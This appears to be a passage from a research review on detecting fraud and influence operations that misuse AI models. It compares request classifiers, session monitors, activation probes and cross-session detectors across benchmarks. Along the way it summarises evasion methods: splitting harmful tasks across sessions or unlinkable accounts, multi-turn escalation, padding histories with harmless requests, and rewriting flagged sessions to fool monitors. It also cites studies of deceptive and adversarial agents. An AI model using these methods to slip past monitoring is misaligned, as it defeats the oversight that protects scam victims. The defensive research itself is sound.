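These figures don't apply to fraud, because the classifiers look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous in anyone's hands, but a letter asking for a deposit is usually harmless. OpenAI also uses two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues, starting with a fast filter that checks whether a conversation is about a dangerous subject such as biology. A similar filter for fraud would have to flag conversations about payments, dating or investments, so it would send a lot of ordinary traffic to the second stage, which would still have to tell scams from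 business letters.

### What operators give away

Operators often tell the model more than they need to. Anthropic reports that the person behind the Bangladeshi video channels wrote that "no one knows the news is fake" and wanted the stories "hot and aggressive". The Iranian operators took care to hide their location but named their cities, institutions and jobs in conversation. The master file in the Emirati operation named the senior officials due to receive the work.

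Some of this is carelessness, but operators also have a practical reason to be open. A model writes better propaganda when it knows the audience, the purpose and what to leave out.

Claude refused some of the most overt requests. It would not name people as militants in the Central African Republic. It also declined to create fake personas on a large scale or help with covert interrogation for a Chinese operation that was recruiting informants in Syria to report on Uyghur fighters. In Malaysia, it objected to wording that evoked a psychological operation.

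A refusal stops one request, but the operator can still continue the project, as happened with the Malaysian platform and apparently with the campaign against Sanae Takaichi. Operators who stated their purpose openly weren't always refused either. The Bangladeshi operator did so and still got the fake news. Anthropic says its "internal detections" found two of the nine influence operations, outside tips led to another two, and its investigators found the other five. It doesn't explain how much those detections relied on the wording of requests.

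*GPTRACKER*, a 2025 survey of OpenAI's GPT Store, gives a broader picture of how openly people advertise misuse. The store lets anyone publish a "GPT", a version of ChatGPT with its own instructions, files and tools. Each GPT has a public name and description, and many have sample prompts. For the survey, Shen, Shen and colleagues collected 755,297 GPTs between March and October 2024 and used a small version of GPT-4o to score each one's public text against OpenAI's rules. Two researchers then checked the 3,166 highest-scoring GPTs and agreed that 2,051 broke the rules, including 544 in the fraud category.

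OpenAI was already using software and people to review GPTs when the researchers reported 1,804 of them in September 2024. Within two weeks, 1,316 were gone. Many had been available for months with the incriminating text publicly visible, so a text check could have caught them earlier. But it would not have stopped a determined builder for long. After a GPT called "Vortex GPT [JAILBROKEN]" disappeared, its builder published another called "Vortex GPT".

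The researchers also held 4,579 test conversations, using the builders' own sample prompts, to find out whether the GPTs worked. Those in the fraud category answered 59% of prompts when they used no tools and 72% when they used OpenAI's built-in tools, such as web browsing. The tests covered only cases the researchers already knew about. At the rate limits on the team's four accounts, sending even one prompt to every GPT would have taken more than a year and a half.

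Nobody knows how many misused GPTs the survey missed, because the hand-labelled sample used to check its scoring included only GPTs that scored at least 0.5 out of 1. This left out any whose descriptions looked innocent. Within that sample, the scoring had a recall of 83% and a precision of 74%.

### When honest users ask for the same thing

Many of the 544 GPTs in the fraud category seem to have been tools for making AI-written text look human, judging by the most common terms in their public text, which included "undetectable", "bypass" and "AI detection". A scammer could use such a tool to seem like a real person, a student could use it to cheat, and an honest writer might use it because a detector had wrongly flagged their work. All three would paste in some text and ask for a more natural version.

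Human judgement doesn't remove this ambiguity. The two researchers who reviewed the flagged GPTs using OpenAI's rules still disagreed on about one case in seven.

The most common request in the documented scams was for a translation. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model to translate the same polite message requesting a €400 deposit, and ten of them are scammers. A check based only on the message cannot distinguish the ten from the rest. If it flags everyone, recall and the false-positive rate are both 100%. If it flags 30% at random, both are about 30%. Precision is about 1% either way, and the AUC is 0.5. A better classifier would do no better, because the text is the same in every case.

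Harmful and harmless requests are rarely identical in practice, and small differences can help tell them apart. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking for invisible characters, oddly broken-up words, and requests whose meaning is far from that of normal traffic. These are signs that someone is disguising a forbidden request, so they are unlikely to appear when a scammer asks for a translation, which needs no disguise.

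### Facts outside the conversation

Sometimes the incriminating fact is entirely outside the text. Shen and colleagues found 446 GPTs connected to 50 malicious web domains, most of them used for phishing. One builder had published 21 GPTs that promoted a trading platform to people interested in cryptocurrency, AI or quantum computing. The descriptions promised free registration and high profits, as many legal adverts do. The link beside them led to a site that security scanners classified as harmless, which redirected visitors to a phishing page.

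The researchers found this by following the links and checking each domain with VirusTotal, a service that combines the verdicts of more than 90 security companies. Reading the descriptions more carefully would not have revealed where the links led. A malicious GPT with a bland description and no link would have escaped both methods.

Checks on individual requests can miss fraud and influence operations because a request may not show any of the facts they depend on, such as what the victim believes, where the money goes, or who is secretly behind the operation. The dating studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, because the lie was in its advertising. Similarly, a request to rewrite a news story from a different political angle doesn't show whether a customer is paying for it or whether it will run under an invented reporter's name.

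The model could ask the user about these things, but it cannot check the answers. The questions would also burden honest agencies more than scammers, because an agency would have to explain its business every time and a scammer could reuse one invented explanation.

### Goals divided into harmless parts

An operator can also spread a harmful goal over several requests, most simply by approaching it gradually within one conversation. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) reports that people who attack models over several turns succeed more than 70% of the time on a standard set of harmful requests, against defences that stop more than 90% of single-message attacks. *TRACE* (2026) attributes the success of multi-turn attacks to defences that judge each message in isolation and so miss how the intent builds up.

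A monitor can address this by reading the whole conversation, but it also needs a sensible way to combine the messages' risk scores. Averaging can hide a risky message, because if nine messages each score 0.1 and the tenth scores 0.9, the average is only 0.18. An attacker could lower the average further by adding harmless messages about something else.

Separate conversations are harder to connect. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested how much an attacker gains by dividing a task among them. They needed questions that well-guarded models would refuse and weak, unguarded models couldn't answer. They used GPT-4.1 to rewrite existing multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects to make them more harmful. They then kept only the questions that Claude refused, that weak models usually got wrong, and to which several capable models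 with few safeguards gave the same answer. Of 4,800 candidates, this left 50 biology questions and some on cybersecurity.

In the attack, a weak model broke each biology question into smaller ones, asked a strong model those, and used the answers to solve the original. When asked directly, GPT-5 answered about 1% of the questions correctly, because it refused nearly all of them. With the most effective version of the attack, the figure rose to 51%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it rose from 3% to 46%. Some of the correct answers were probably guesses, since the questions were multiple choice.

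Refusals still gave some protection. GPT-5 answered only 48% of the smaller questions, so many of them evidently still looked dangerous. Dividing a task also gave the attacker worse results on questions that the strong model was willing to answer directly.

Brown and colleagues then tested whether monitors could detect the divided questions. For comparison, they used pieces of similar biology questions that models answer freely, so a monitor couldn't succeed just by recognising the subject. Llama Guard, an open classifier from Meta, did little better than guessing. Training it on examples of the attack helped, and so did letting a monitor read a user's requests together:

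| Monitor | What it read | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard, as released | One request | 0.60 |
| Llama Guard, trained on the attack | One request | 0.76 |
| Llama Guard, trained on the attack | A user's most suspicious requests | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | One request | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 70B | A user's most suspicious requests | 0.86 |

For the last type of input, the trained Llama Guard scored each of a user's requests, of which there were up to 400, and kept the 30 most suspicious. Another model, or Llama Guard again, read those 30 together and decided whether the user was harmful. The researchers describe the method as relatively inexpensive because it needs only a short list for each user and one extra call to a model, but they don't give a price. The short list is similar to the compact bundles of evidence in *Magnet*.

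Reading a user's requests together caught a good part of what checks on single requests missed, if the model was good enough at connecting them. It closed about half the gap between the larger model's original score and a perfect one, but only about an eighth of the gap for the smaller model. The comparison slightly overstates the method's benefit, since judging a user from 30 requests is easier than judging one request. Attackers could also weaken the method by mixing in many harmless requests, which sharply increased false alarms.

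The method would probably work less well on scams. It scores requests one at a time to decide which to keep, so at least some of them have to look suspicious on their own. Part of a question about a dangerous virus often will, but an advert for a holiday flat, a reply to a family and a list of deposits probably won't. The monitor might instead fill its list with the user's odd but innocent questions.

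It also assumes that all requests come from one identifiable user. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that if an attacker uses identities the provider cannot link, even a monitor that interprets every request perfectly can't detect whether the same person is collecting the answers.

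## Monitoring an agent's actions within one session

An agent's tool calls can reveal facts that the requests leave out, such as the three deposits for the same flat in the holiday scam. A session monitor is a program, usually a second language model, that reads the trace and flags sessions that look like misuse. Published tests, almost none of which involved scams, suggest that such monitors are fairly good at recognising a harmful session but much worse at identifying when it becomes harmful.

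### The parts of a session monitor

A monitor's designer has to decide how much of the session the monitor reads. Reading only the agent's latest message takes the least compute. A monitor that reads the whole conversation can connect the three deposits, but it has to reread the earlier messages each time it makes a judgment. In a session of 40 messages with 200 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), reading every message once takes 8,000 tokens, while rereading the conversation so far at every message takes 164,000.

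Pramod and colleagues also tested a compromise that uses two calls to a model. The first call picks out at least five quotations from the conversation that bear on how suspicious the agent looks. The second gives the score, based only on those quotations and the user's opening request. Other monitors in their study read only the messages from the user and the tools, and none from the agent.

The designer also chooses how often the monitor judges. Judging once at the end of a session takes little compute, but by then the deposits have arrived. The guard model in *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues) judges each tool call before it executes, so it can stop a payment. *Undercurrent*, a software library for monitoring live models (Khatri, 2026), lets a provider choose between two arrangements. In one, the model waits for a verdict before it writes the next token. In the other, the monitor runs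 alongside the model without delaying it, but the agent may have taken further steps by the time a flag arrives. A provider that makes the model wait must also decide whether to stop the agent or let it continue when the monitor is slow or fails. The sensible choice probably depends on the tool, since letting a web search through does little harm but a bank transfer is hard to reverse.

Most of the monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested gave a suspicion score from 1 to 10, averaged over five attempts. In one family of monitors, longer reasoning before the score multiplied the amount of text generated by 49 to 80 but raised the AUC by only 0.01 to 0.04. On a different underlying model, it multiplied the text by 38 to 113 and slightly lowered the AUC.

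Once a message's score reaches the threshold, the provider can pause the agent, block it or send the session to a person.

### When a flag comes in time

Most tests measure only whether a monitor correctly classifies a session as harmful or harmless. *ATBench* (2026), for example, labels whole sessions rather than individual steps, so it can't distinguish a monitor that stops a theft from one that reports it afterwards. Pramod and colleagues added timing by defining a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to an action that is harmful in itself and closes at the tool call that carries out the overall goal. A monitor's first flag counts only if it falls on the message that opens the window, the message that closes it, or one in between.

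The main example is a simulated phishing attack on a company. The user never states the goal and mixes the steps of the attack with unrelated, harmless requests. The messages are numbered 0 to 71.

| Message | What the agent does | A first flag here is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Says it will look up the company's employee portal | Too early |
| 14 | Drafts an email designed to collect passwords | Too early |
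| 25 | Commits to sending the email to staff | In the window |
| 32 | Sends the emails | In the window |
| 41–44 | Collects the replies and saves the passwords | In the window |
| 51 | Logs in to the portal as an employee | In the window |
| 67 | Commits to mailing stolen financial data to the attacker | In the window |
| 68 | Sends the data | In the window (last chance) |
| 71 | Reports that the work is complete | Too late |

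The draft at message 14 falls outside the window because an unsent email harms nobody. That is a defensible rule for deciding when to interrupt an agent, but an investigator would want to know about the draft.

The window also allows late flags. A flag at message 67 earns the same credit as one at message 25, although by message 67 employees have given away their passwords and the agent has broken into the portal. The problem would be worse in a scam with many victims. If the operator's goal is to collect 100 deposits, a monitor could flag the session after 99 of them and still be inside the window.

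### Misuse by the user

Pramod and colleagues built the benchmark from about 6,200 synthetic sessions. For misuse by the user, they took 582 harmful and 583 harmless tasks from an earlier dataset and divided each into a series of requests. Gemma 4, an open model, completed the sessions. Another 582 sessions mixed unrelated requests into the harmful ones. The rest of the benchmark covers agents that outsiders try to hijack and agents that refuse to continue.

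The researchers ran 17 monitor configurations over these sessions. The table gives the results of four of them on misuse by the user, with Gemma 4 also acting as the monitor. For the last two columns, each monitor could flag at most 10% of the harmless sessions.

| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC | Harmful sessions flagged | First flag in the window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's latest message | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
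| The whole conversation, judging its overall intent | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The whole conversation, judging the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Quotations from the conversation | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |

The monitor that judged intent and the one that judged actions were about equally good at separating harmful sessions from harmless ones. The intent monitor did very slightly better than the action monitor on every model that ran both of these and the monitor that read only the latest message. When a user directs the misuse, the requests and actions are part of the same plan, so focusing on the actions adds little if the monitor can read all the requests.

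When the operator added unrelated requests to a harmful session, the share of harmful sessions that were flagged fell by only one to five percentage points. Monitors running on small models also did reasonably well. Both monitors that read the whole conversation kept an AUC of at least 0.90 on a model with only 2 billion parameters, small enough for an ordinary laptop.

Most of the action monitor's advantage in timing, 43.3% against the intent monitor's 16.6%, comes from where the window opens. The intent monitor also judged the user's messages, and it often flagged the request just before the agent committed to carrying it out. Because the window opens with the agent's message, that flag came one message too early to count, though a provider would be unlikely to mind the earlier warning. When the researchers counted only scores on the agent's messages, the intent monitor's share rose to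 41.0%.

Both figures also depend on a favourable threshold. Suppose a monitor scores the phishing draft at message 14 as 7 and the commitment at message 25 as 9. A threshold of 6 would flag the session too early, 8 would flag it inside the window, and 9.5 would miss the attack. The best threshold for timing is therefore hard to guess in advance, and the researchers chose it using the same sessions on which they reported results. When they instead fixed the threshold beforehand on a separate set of harmless sessions, the action monitor flagged 21.4% of harmful sessions inside the window and the intent monitor 3.8%. Across 500 such trials with different sets, the monitor that read only the latest message did slightly better on timing than the action monitor, 33% against 26%.

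The labels add more uncertainty. Claude Opus 5 labelled the message where each window opened. When the researchers had another company's model label 40 of the sessions independently, the two models' labels matched exactly in 27.

### Hijacked agents are a different problem

Judging actions made a much larger difference when an outsider had planted a malicious instruction in a tool result. The action monitor had an AUC of 0.985, compared with 0.521 for the intent monitor.

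The intent monitor failed because it looked for malicious content, and the malicious instruction appeared in every session, including the harmless ones, where the agent read it and ignored it. The monitor gave the maximum score to 63% of the harmless sessions, so no threshold could catch any malicious session without also flagging most of the harmless ones. The action monitor checked whether the agent obeyed the instruction, which was an easier task.

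This result supports judging actions to protect an honest user's agent, but it provides little evidence about catching scammers, who don't need to hijack an agent that already follows their orders. The evidence that judging actions helps against fraudulent operators is the timing result, which is much weaker.

Other benchmarks of agent sessions mostly cover the same kinds of accidents and attacks. *TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 general-purpose models and 7 specialised guard models on more than 1,000 sessions covering 12 kinds of risk, including injected instructions, privacy leaks, invented facts and mismatches between an agent and its tools. The general-purpose models consistently did better than the specialised ones. The monitors were no less accurate on long sessions, and they got better at detecting risks in the later stages as they saw more of the agent's actions.

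In *TraceSafe*, monitors' success correlated strongly (0.79) with their skill at handling structured data, the format in which agents call tools, and hardly at all with their resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's refusals. Chen and colleagues concluded that monitors are limited more by difficulty reading tool calls than by weak safety training. Pramod and colleagues found no sign of this in their sessions, where giving the guard models the messages in a simpler layout changed the AUC by at most 0.019. They think the guards were checking for the wrong things. The two results don't quite conflict, because a clearer layout doesn't make a model better at reading structured data, but a correlation across 20 models is weak evidence about the cause.

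### Early flags and refused requests

When monitors flagged user misuse outside the harm window, they nearly always did so before it opened. Of 21 early flags examined from three monitors, 18 fell on preparation, such as drafting a phishing message, forging a document or searching for a target's passwords. Two fell on steps that were already harmful, so the monitor was right and the label had put the start of harm too late. One was a mistake, in which the monitor flagged the agent for reading the user's own mailbox. Opening the window four messages sooner raised the share of timely flags by 14 to 27 percentage points.

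Whether an early flag is a failure depends on what the provider does with it. Banning the user at message 14 may punish a security trainer who writes fake phishing emails for staff courses. If the provider instead starts watching the session more closely, it loses little if the draft is harmless and has 11 more messages in which to prepare if it isn't.

The same tendency causes false alarms when the agent refuses. Pramod and colleagues copied harmful sessions up to the first harmful commitment and replaced that step with a refusal, so the agent never did the harm. Monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these sessions with most of the models tested, although their thresholds were set to flag no more than 10% of ordinary harmless sessions. They flagged the preparation before the refusal and almost never the refusal itself.

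The intent monitor flagged between 82% and 99% of the refused sessions on nearly every model, and usually scored the refusal message above 8 out of 10. When an agent declines because the requests look like fraud, its refusal signals to the monitor that the user is planning fraud.

Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because the agent has already refused and there is nothing left to prevent. A fraud investigator might still find them useful. For example, a record of Claude's refusals could have helped identify the operators of the Malaysian platform. But each flag takes up a reviewer's time, and the user might have misunderstood the rules.

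The 10% limit on false alarms is far too loose for automatic blocking. At that rate, a provider would interrupt one honest session in ten, while the system that Cunningham and colleagues ran on real traffic refused one request in 2,000. When Pramod and colleagues lowered the limit to 2%, five of the six combinations of main monitor and threat type had no usable threshold, because too many harmless sessions had received the highest possible score.

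The benchmark doesn't measure how well a monitor would detect misuse by an operator who is trying to evade it. In a small experiment, a model took sessions that the monitor had caught and reworded what the agent said about its work, using the monitor's explanations of its flags. The model had up to five attempts at each session. At its usual threshold, the action monitor missed one of the 40 sessions of user misuse and none of the 40 hijacked ones. However, the model could change only the agent's words, not its tool calls. A real operator can also choose different actions, or do the most incriminating step by hand.

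Pramod and colleagues contrast this with SLEIGHT-Bench, a set of 40 attacks in which the agent is the adversary and can plan its actions to avoid detection. At a 1% false-positive rate, a monitor running on Claude Opus 4.6 missed 20 of the attacks in all ten trials. A capable fraudster would probably evade monitoring better than the model that only reworded messages, but nobody has measured how much better.

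### Reading the model's internal activity

A probe, like the one Cunningham and colleagues use to screen requests, learns which patterns in a model's activations (its internal numbers) accompany harmful activity. In an agent session, it can check every token, including those in which the agent plans its next tool call.

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, describe a probe for Beam, a model made by their company, Reflection AI. For each token, the probe takes 5,120 numbers from one layer of the model and condenses them to 64. It combines these with a running memory of the session to produce a harm score. The researchers trained it on more than a million labelled chunks of agent sessions, each a single request, action or explanation.

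The researchers compared the probe with general-purpose language models that read the text of each chunk and the conversation before it. The table compares the probe with Kimi K3, which caught more harmful chunks than the other language models. They set both monitors' thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set, then ran the monitors on new sessions.

| | Probe | Kimi K3 reading text |
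| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful chunks flagged | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful sessions flagged at least once | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions flagged at least once | 5.4% | 5.9% |

The probe beat Kimi K3 by 20 points at finding the harmful chunks within a session. The two performed almost equally well over whole sessions, because a session usually contains several harmful chunks and a monitor needs to catch only one. Kimi K3 flagged 85% of harmful requests but only 68% of the harmful chunks that came from the agent, while the probe flagged more than 92% of each.

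The gap over whole sessions was wider at a stricter setting meant to flag at most 1% of harmless sessions. The probe flagged 80% of the harmful sessions, the best text monitor flagged 73% and Kimi K3 flagged 65%.

Part of this lead may come from the probe's training rather than its access to activations. The text monitors had only written instructions, whereas the probe had learned from a million examples labelled under the same policy as the test. *Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) made a fairer comparison between a probe and a model fully retrained to classify sessions, using the same underlying model and training sessions for both. The probe, applied to the unmodified model, did about as well as the retrained model. It took far fewer resources to train, with roughly a millionth as many adjustable parameters. Adding a probe to the retrained model improved the results further.

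The Reflection AI researchers also recorded when the probe first raised an alert in the 2,828 harmful test sessions. The alert came within the first harmful chunk in 56% of sessions, earlier in 10% and later in 28%. It never came in the remaining 6%. These shares aren't comparable with the harm-window results, because the first harmful chunk can be a user's request, and a late alert might still come before the damage. Some of the early alerts were probably correct, since the researchers looked at supposedly harmless chunks that the probe had flagged in harmful sessions and thought many did contain harm.

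The text monitors did better than the probe in two other tests. Of 3,217 harmless programming sessions, the probe flagged about 18 (0.56%) and Kimi K3 flagged one, although Kimi K3 judged each session as a whole while the probe checked every token. On isolated requests about hacking, all three text monitors did better than the probe when few false alarms were allowed.

The probe would also have caught most of the successful attacks in an existing set of 15,507 attempts to get round Beam's safeguards, reducing the share of attempts that succeeded unnoticed from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacker had never faced the probe, so it could not have adapted to it, but it would still have succeeded unnoticed at least once on 16 of the 88 forbidden tasks.

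Running the probe slowed Beam's total output by 4.8% with 64 simultaneous users, or by 0.6% if the provider added a fifth graphics processor to the four that ran the model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that, in tests on hacking requests, pairing probes with a language model that reads the text gave the best accuracy with little computation. Google has since used probes to detect misuse in the public versions of Gemini.

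### Could a probe detect fraud?

Nobody in these studies trained a probe on fraud, and two results suggest that the existing probes wouldn't transfer well to it. Jiao and Anderson tested probes on six sets of agent sessions, using a score out of 100 that balances missed cases against false alarms. Their best probe scored 86.2 when its training data included sessions from all six sets, compared with 62.3 for the best guard model. When they left each set out of the training data in turn and tested the probe on that set, its average score fell to 65.7, compared with 61.1 for the guard model. On the *TraceSafe* sessions, the probe's score fell from 86.5 to 48.3, about level with an old version of Llama Guard.

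Alfano and colleagues had a similar problem with artificial data. A probe trained only on their simulated attacks worked well on new simulated attacks but much less well on sessions from real use and outside suppliers. Adding some of those sessions to the training data closed much of the gap. To detect fraud this way, a provider would need labelled sessions from real scams, and the accounts it has already banned would be an obvious source.

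A high AUC would not be enough to show that such a probe was ready for use. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on agents that falsify information under pressure, where the deception is by the agent, not its operator. The AUC was 0.979, but the probe caught only 57% of the deceptive sessions at a threshold allowing a 2% false-positive rate on neutral messages, and 19% at 1%.

Evidence of fraud can also be missing from the session, which is mostly not a problem with hacking. A monitor can see a command that wipes a company's database, but a probe can't recover facts that the model never received. In the dating-app operation, for example, the lie was in advertising that Claude never saw. A probe, or a text monitor that could read Claude's reasoning, might have detected the few exchanges in which Claude recognised harm, but neither would have had much evidence in the rest.

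Only the organisation running a model can attach a probe to it, so probes are useful to providers but not to banks or social media platforms.

### Tests on scams

*When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025) comes closest of these studies to a test on fraud. It simulated a social media platform on which malicious agents tried to defraud others. A monitor running on DeepSeek-V3 read each agent's posts and comments, gave the agent a risk score between 0 and 1, and banned it if the score was too high. Bans cut the fraud success rate from 15.0% to 3.0% when the malicious agents also used DeepSeek-V3, and from 10.0% to 2.0% when they used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Against the DeepSeek-V3 agents, the monitor had a recall of 74.5% and a precision of 100%, so it banned no innocent agents.

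That precision would probably fall on a real platform. The harmless agents all ran on a third model, Qwen-2.5-32B, so differences in writing style may have helped the monitor tell them from the fraudsters. The monitor also read an agent's public posts, as a platform's staff could, rather than the private tool calls in a session trace. The benchmark by Pramod and colleagues includes phishing but has no separate results for fraud, and none of these studies tests a monitor on an influence operation.

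A session monitor could have recorded much more of some documented operations than others. The agent that impersonated an Iranian activist took many actions that a monitor could record, from reading his old posts to messaging his contacts. The network of 70 fake news sites involved almost no such actions, because the agency's own software could publish each article after the session had ended.

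## Linking sessions and accounts to find a campaign

A monitor reading single sessions from the network of 70 fake news sites would mostly have seen Claude rewriting articles, which is ordinary work. No single session or article contained either of the two clues Anthropic used to identify the campaign. Anthropic detected signs of coordination on 11 September 2025, when the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The sites looked independent, but they all ran on the same hosting setup, which Anthropic used to trace them to one Claude account.

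Some misuse is harmful only in bulk. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, discusses users who ask Claude to click a button on a website. Such a user may be testing the site or taking part in click fraud, which makes advertisers pay for fake visits. A reviewer can't tell which from one click, but probably can from ten thousand clicks on the same advert by forty accounts.

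Other campaigns split the work across sessions so that each one produces only a harmless-looking part, such as a login page or an email. To find either kind of campaign, a provider has to work out which sessions belong together and then judge them as a group.

### Signals that link the parts

The cases published in 2026 contain several kinds of link, and each also has innocent explanations.

| Link | Example | Innocent explanation |
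| --- | --- | --- |
| Same template or batch size | The Kenyan operator requested exactly 50 tweets at a time | Many customers use the same program |
| Timing | More than 250 commenting accounts for the 70 sites, most created in June and July 2025 | A popular event brings in many new users |
| Same instruction file | The "Deadshot" master file, reused in hundreds of sessions | Colleagues share a style guide |
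| Shared hosting, network or payment | 70 news sites on one hosting setup | A web agency hosts many clients |
| Match with published content | A post on Sputnik Africa's X account, identical to Claude's text | Somebody copied a public post |

Many unrelated accounts at a large provider will match by coincidence. Suppose that one in 100 pairs of unrelated accounts use the same template and one in 200 share a network address. If these matches are independent, one pair in 20,000 will have both. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so about 25 million unrelated pairs would match on both. Investigators therefore need rarer links, such as a private instruction file, or more independent ones. Independence is hard to guarantee, since two customers of the same reseller may share a network address and software without knowing each other.

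OpenAI used several pieces of evidence to link the Tech and Tariffs campaign to a second group of X accounts, which had been falsely claiming that ChatGPT had exposed their data. Several accounts in this group reposted a post that one of the campaign's ChatGPT accounts had written, accusing US intelligence agencies of hacking mobile networks. On another occasion, accounts from both groups quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours. OpenAI checked every account that had quoted it, and all of them looked fake. They were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers.

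ChatGPT had apparently written nothing for the group that complained about leaked data, so OpenAI could not have found that group by searching for its own model's text. An X account in the campaign had posted images of the Philippine president that an earlier Chinese operation had also used, but OpenAI decided that this overlap was not enough to prove a connection, since anyone can copy an image.

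Operators can also work together without sharing account details. The people behind the MEK operation shared no account infrastructure and showed no visible coordination, but Anthropic found the same playbook in every workspace of their agent platform.

### Adding up the pieces of a scheme

*Magnet*, an August 2026 paper by Natalie Isak and Matthew Dressman, measured how much an attacker gains by spreading a task over several sessions. The researchers divided two harmful goals into steps, five for a phishing kit and three for an incendiary device, and gave each step an innocent pretext. They delivered the steps to nine models in three ways: all in one request, one at a time in the same conversation, or each in a new session. A later session could receive a file or an address from an earlier one, but none of the conversation. They ran each combination of model, goal and delivery method 20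 times, for a total of 1,080 runs.

A checklist measured how much of each goal the attacker achieved, with eight points for phishing and six for the device. An attack counted as successful if it earned at least half the points. On average, attacks succeeded in 18.7% of runs with a single request, 26% with several turns and 37.4% with separate sessions. Among the failed attacks, refusals became less common as the researchers spread the task more widely, which suggests that models refuse less when they can't see the whole plan.

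The averages combine models with very different results. Separate sessions gave little or no advantage against Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.6 Sol never produced a login page or a phishing email in its 60 phishing runs, while GPT-5 mini produced a login page in 82% of its runs.

The checklist also gave some points too easily. Two of the eight phishing points were for leaving "demo" or "sample" labels off the page and the email, and GPT-5.6 Sol earned each of these points in about 22% of its runs without having made a page or email to label. The absolute success rates are therefore probably somewhat too high. The comparison between the three kinds of delivery is more reliable because the same checklist applied to all three.

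Isak and Dressman's proposed detector, also called Magnet, records what the agent produced and ignores what the user asked for. Experts first list the components that each known scheme requires. After each session, a language model reads the agent's output and marks every component as present (1) or absent (0), producing a row of digits called a bit vector. Magnet combines all of a user's vectors with an OR operation, which gives a 1 for any component that appeared in at least one session. It flags the user once the combined vector covers a chosen share of any one scheme's components.

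Here is an invented example with five components and a threshold of four:

| Session | Employee's address | Page with company branding | Form that saves passwords | Password-reset email | Link from email to page | User's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Looks up a contact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2. Builds a login page | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 3. Suggests recipes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
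| 4. Redesigns the page | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 5. Writes an email | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 (flag) |
| 6. Adds a link | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The recipes don't lower the total, although they would if the detector averaged the sessions. The second version of the page doesn't raise the total, and the user's pretext doesn't affect it because the detector doesn't use the pretext as input.

An honest web developer rebuilding a client's account system would also produce the last four components and be flagged, because any company with customer accounts needs a branded login page, a form, a password-reset email and a link between them. Unlike the scammer, the developer has the client's permission, but no component of the vector records that.

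### How well Magnet worked

Isak and Dressman compared three detectors on 336 scenarios, all using the same underlying model. One judged each session separately. Another, which they call compression, selected the 20 messages from a user's history that most resembled descriptions of known schemes and judged those together. They summarised performance with F1, a score that is high only when precision and recall are both high:

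F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each session separately | 44.6% | 96.2% | 61.0% |
| Compression | 72.0% | 94.5% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | about 95% (implied by the other two figures) | 84.0% |

These percentages are consistent with an even split of 168 attacks and 168 harmless histories. If that was the split, the per-session detector caught 75 attacks with three false alarms, compression caught 121 with seven, and Magnet caught 126 with six. The two methods that looked across sessions therefore caught far more attacks than the per-session detector, and differed little from each other.

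The researchers argue that Magnet is harder to evade than compression, because an attacker can flood compression's shortlist with copies of one message and push the others out. When they repeated one session's messages 25 times, compression's recall fell from 59% to 43%, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%. With 15 copies, however, compression's recall rose to 71% and Magnet's fell to 62%. Extra sessions can't remove a 1 from Magnet's combined vector, so something other than the combining step must have caused its losses. For example, the model's output for some sessions may have changed. With only 100 attacks in the test, some of the difference between the detectors could be noise.

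Magnet can recognise only schemes that experts have already described, and the test covered just two. The researchers also assumed that the attacker used one user ID and did not adapt to the detector. If the phishing operator in the example had used a different account for each component, each account's total would have been only one out of five.

Another weakness is that the harmless histories came from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and from failed attacks. WildChat users probably produced few of the components that web developers and marketing agencies produce at work, so false alarms could be more common among those customers. Even at the tested false-alarm rate of about 3.6% (six in 168), only about 2% of Magnet's flags would be correct if one user in 1,000 were assembling such a scheme.

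Influence operations would be even harder to describe as a list of components. An expert might list invented biographies, batches of short posts, image prompts and a publishing schedule, but a lawful advertising agency could produce all four in its ordinary work for a client.

### When the attacker adapts

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested detectors against an attacker who rewrites the sessions that a monitor has flagged. The benchmark has 26 attacks, 14 ordinary harmless histories and 14 that look suspicious but are harmless. Each scenario gives an agent a job with rules. For example, a customer-support agent must not share passwords. Each attack spreads a violation of those rules over 20 to 40 sessions.

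Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the scenarios in three ways. It read each session separately, read every user message from all the sessions in order, or read a shortlist of up to 50 messages that a separate program had picked as the most surprising. Claude Opus 4.7 then tried to rewrite the 113 sessions that the per-session judge had flagged, making them look like authorised work while keeping concrete details such as web addresses and file names. It had up to six attempts at each session and succeeded with 90.

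| What the judge read | Attacks caught (of 26) | Caught after rewriting | False alarms, ordinary (of 14) | False alarms, suspicious-looking (of 14) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each session separately | 26 | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| All messages together | 23 | 13 | 0 | 7 |
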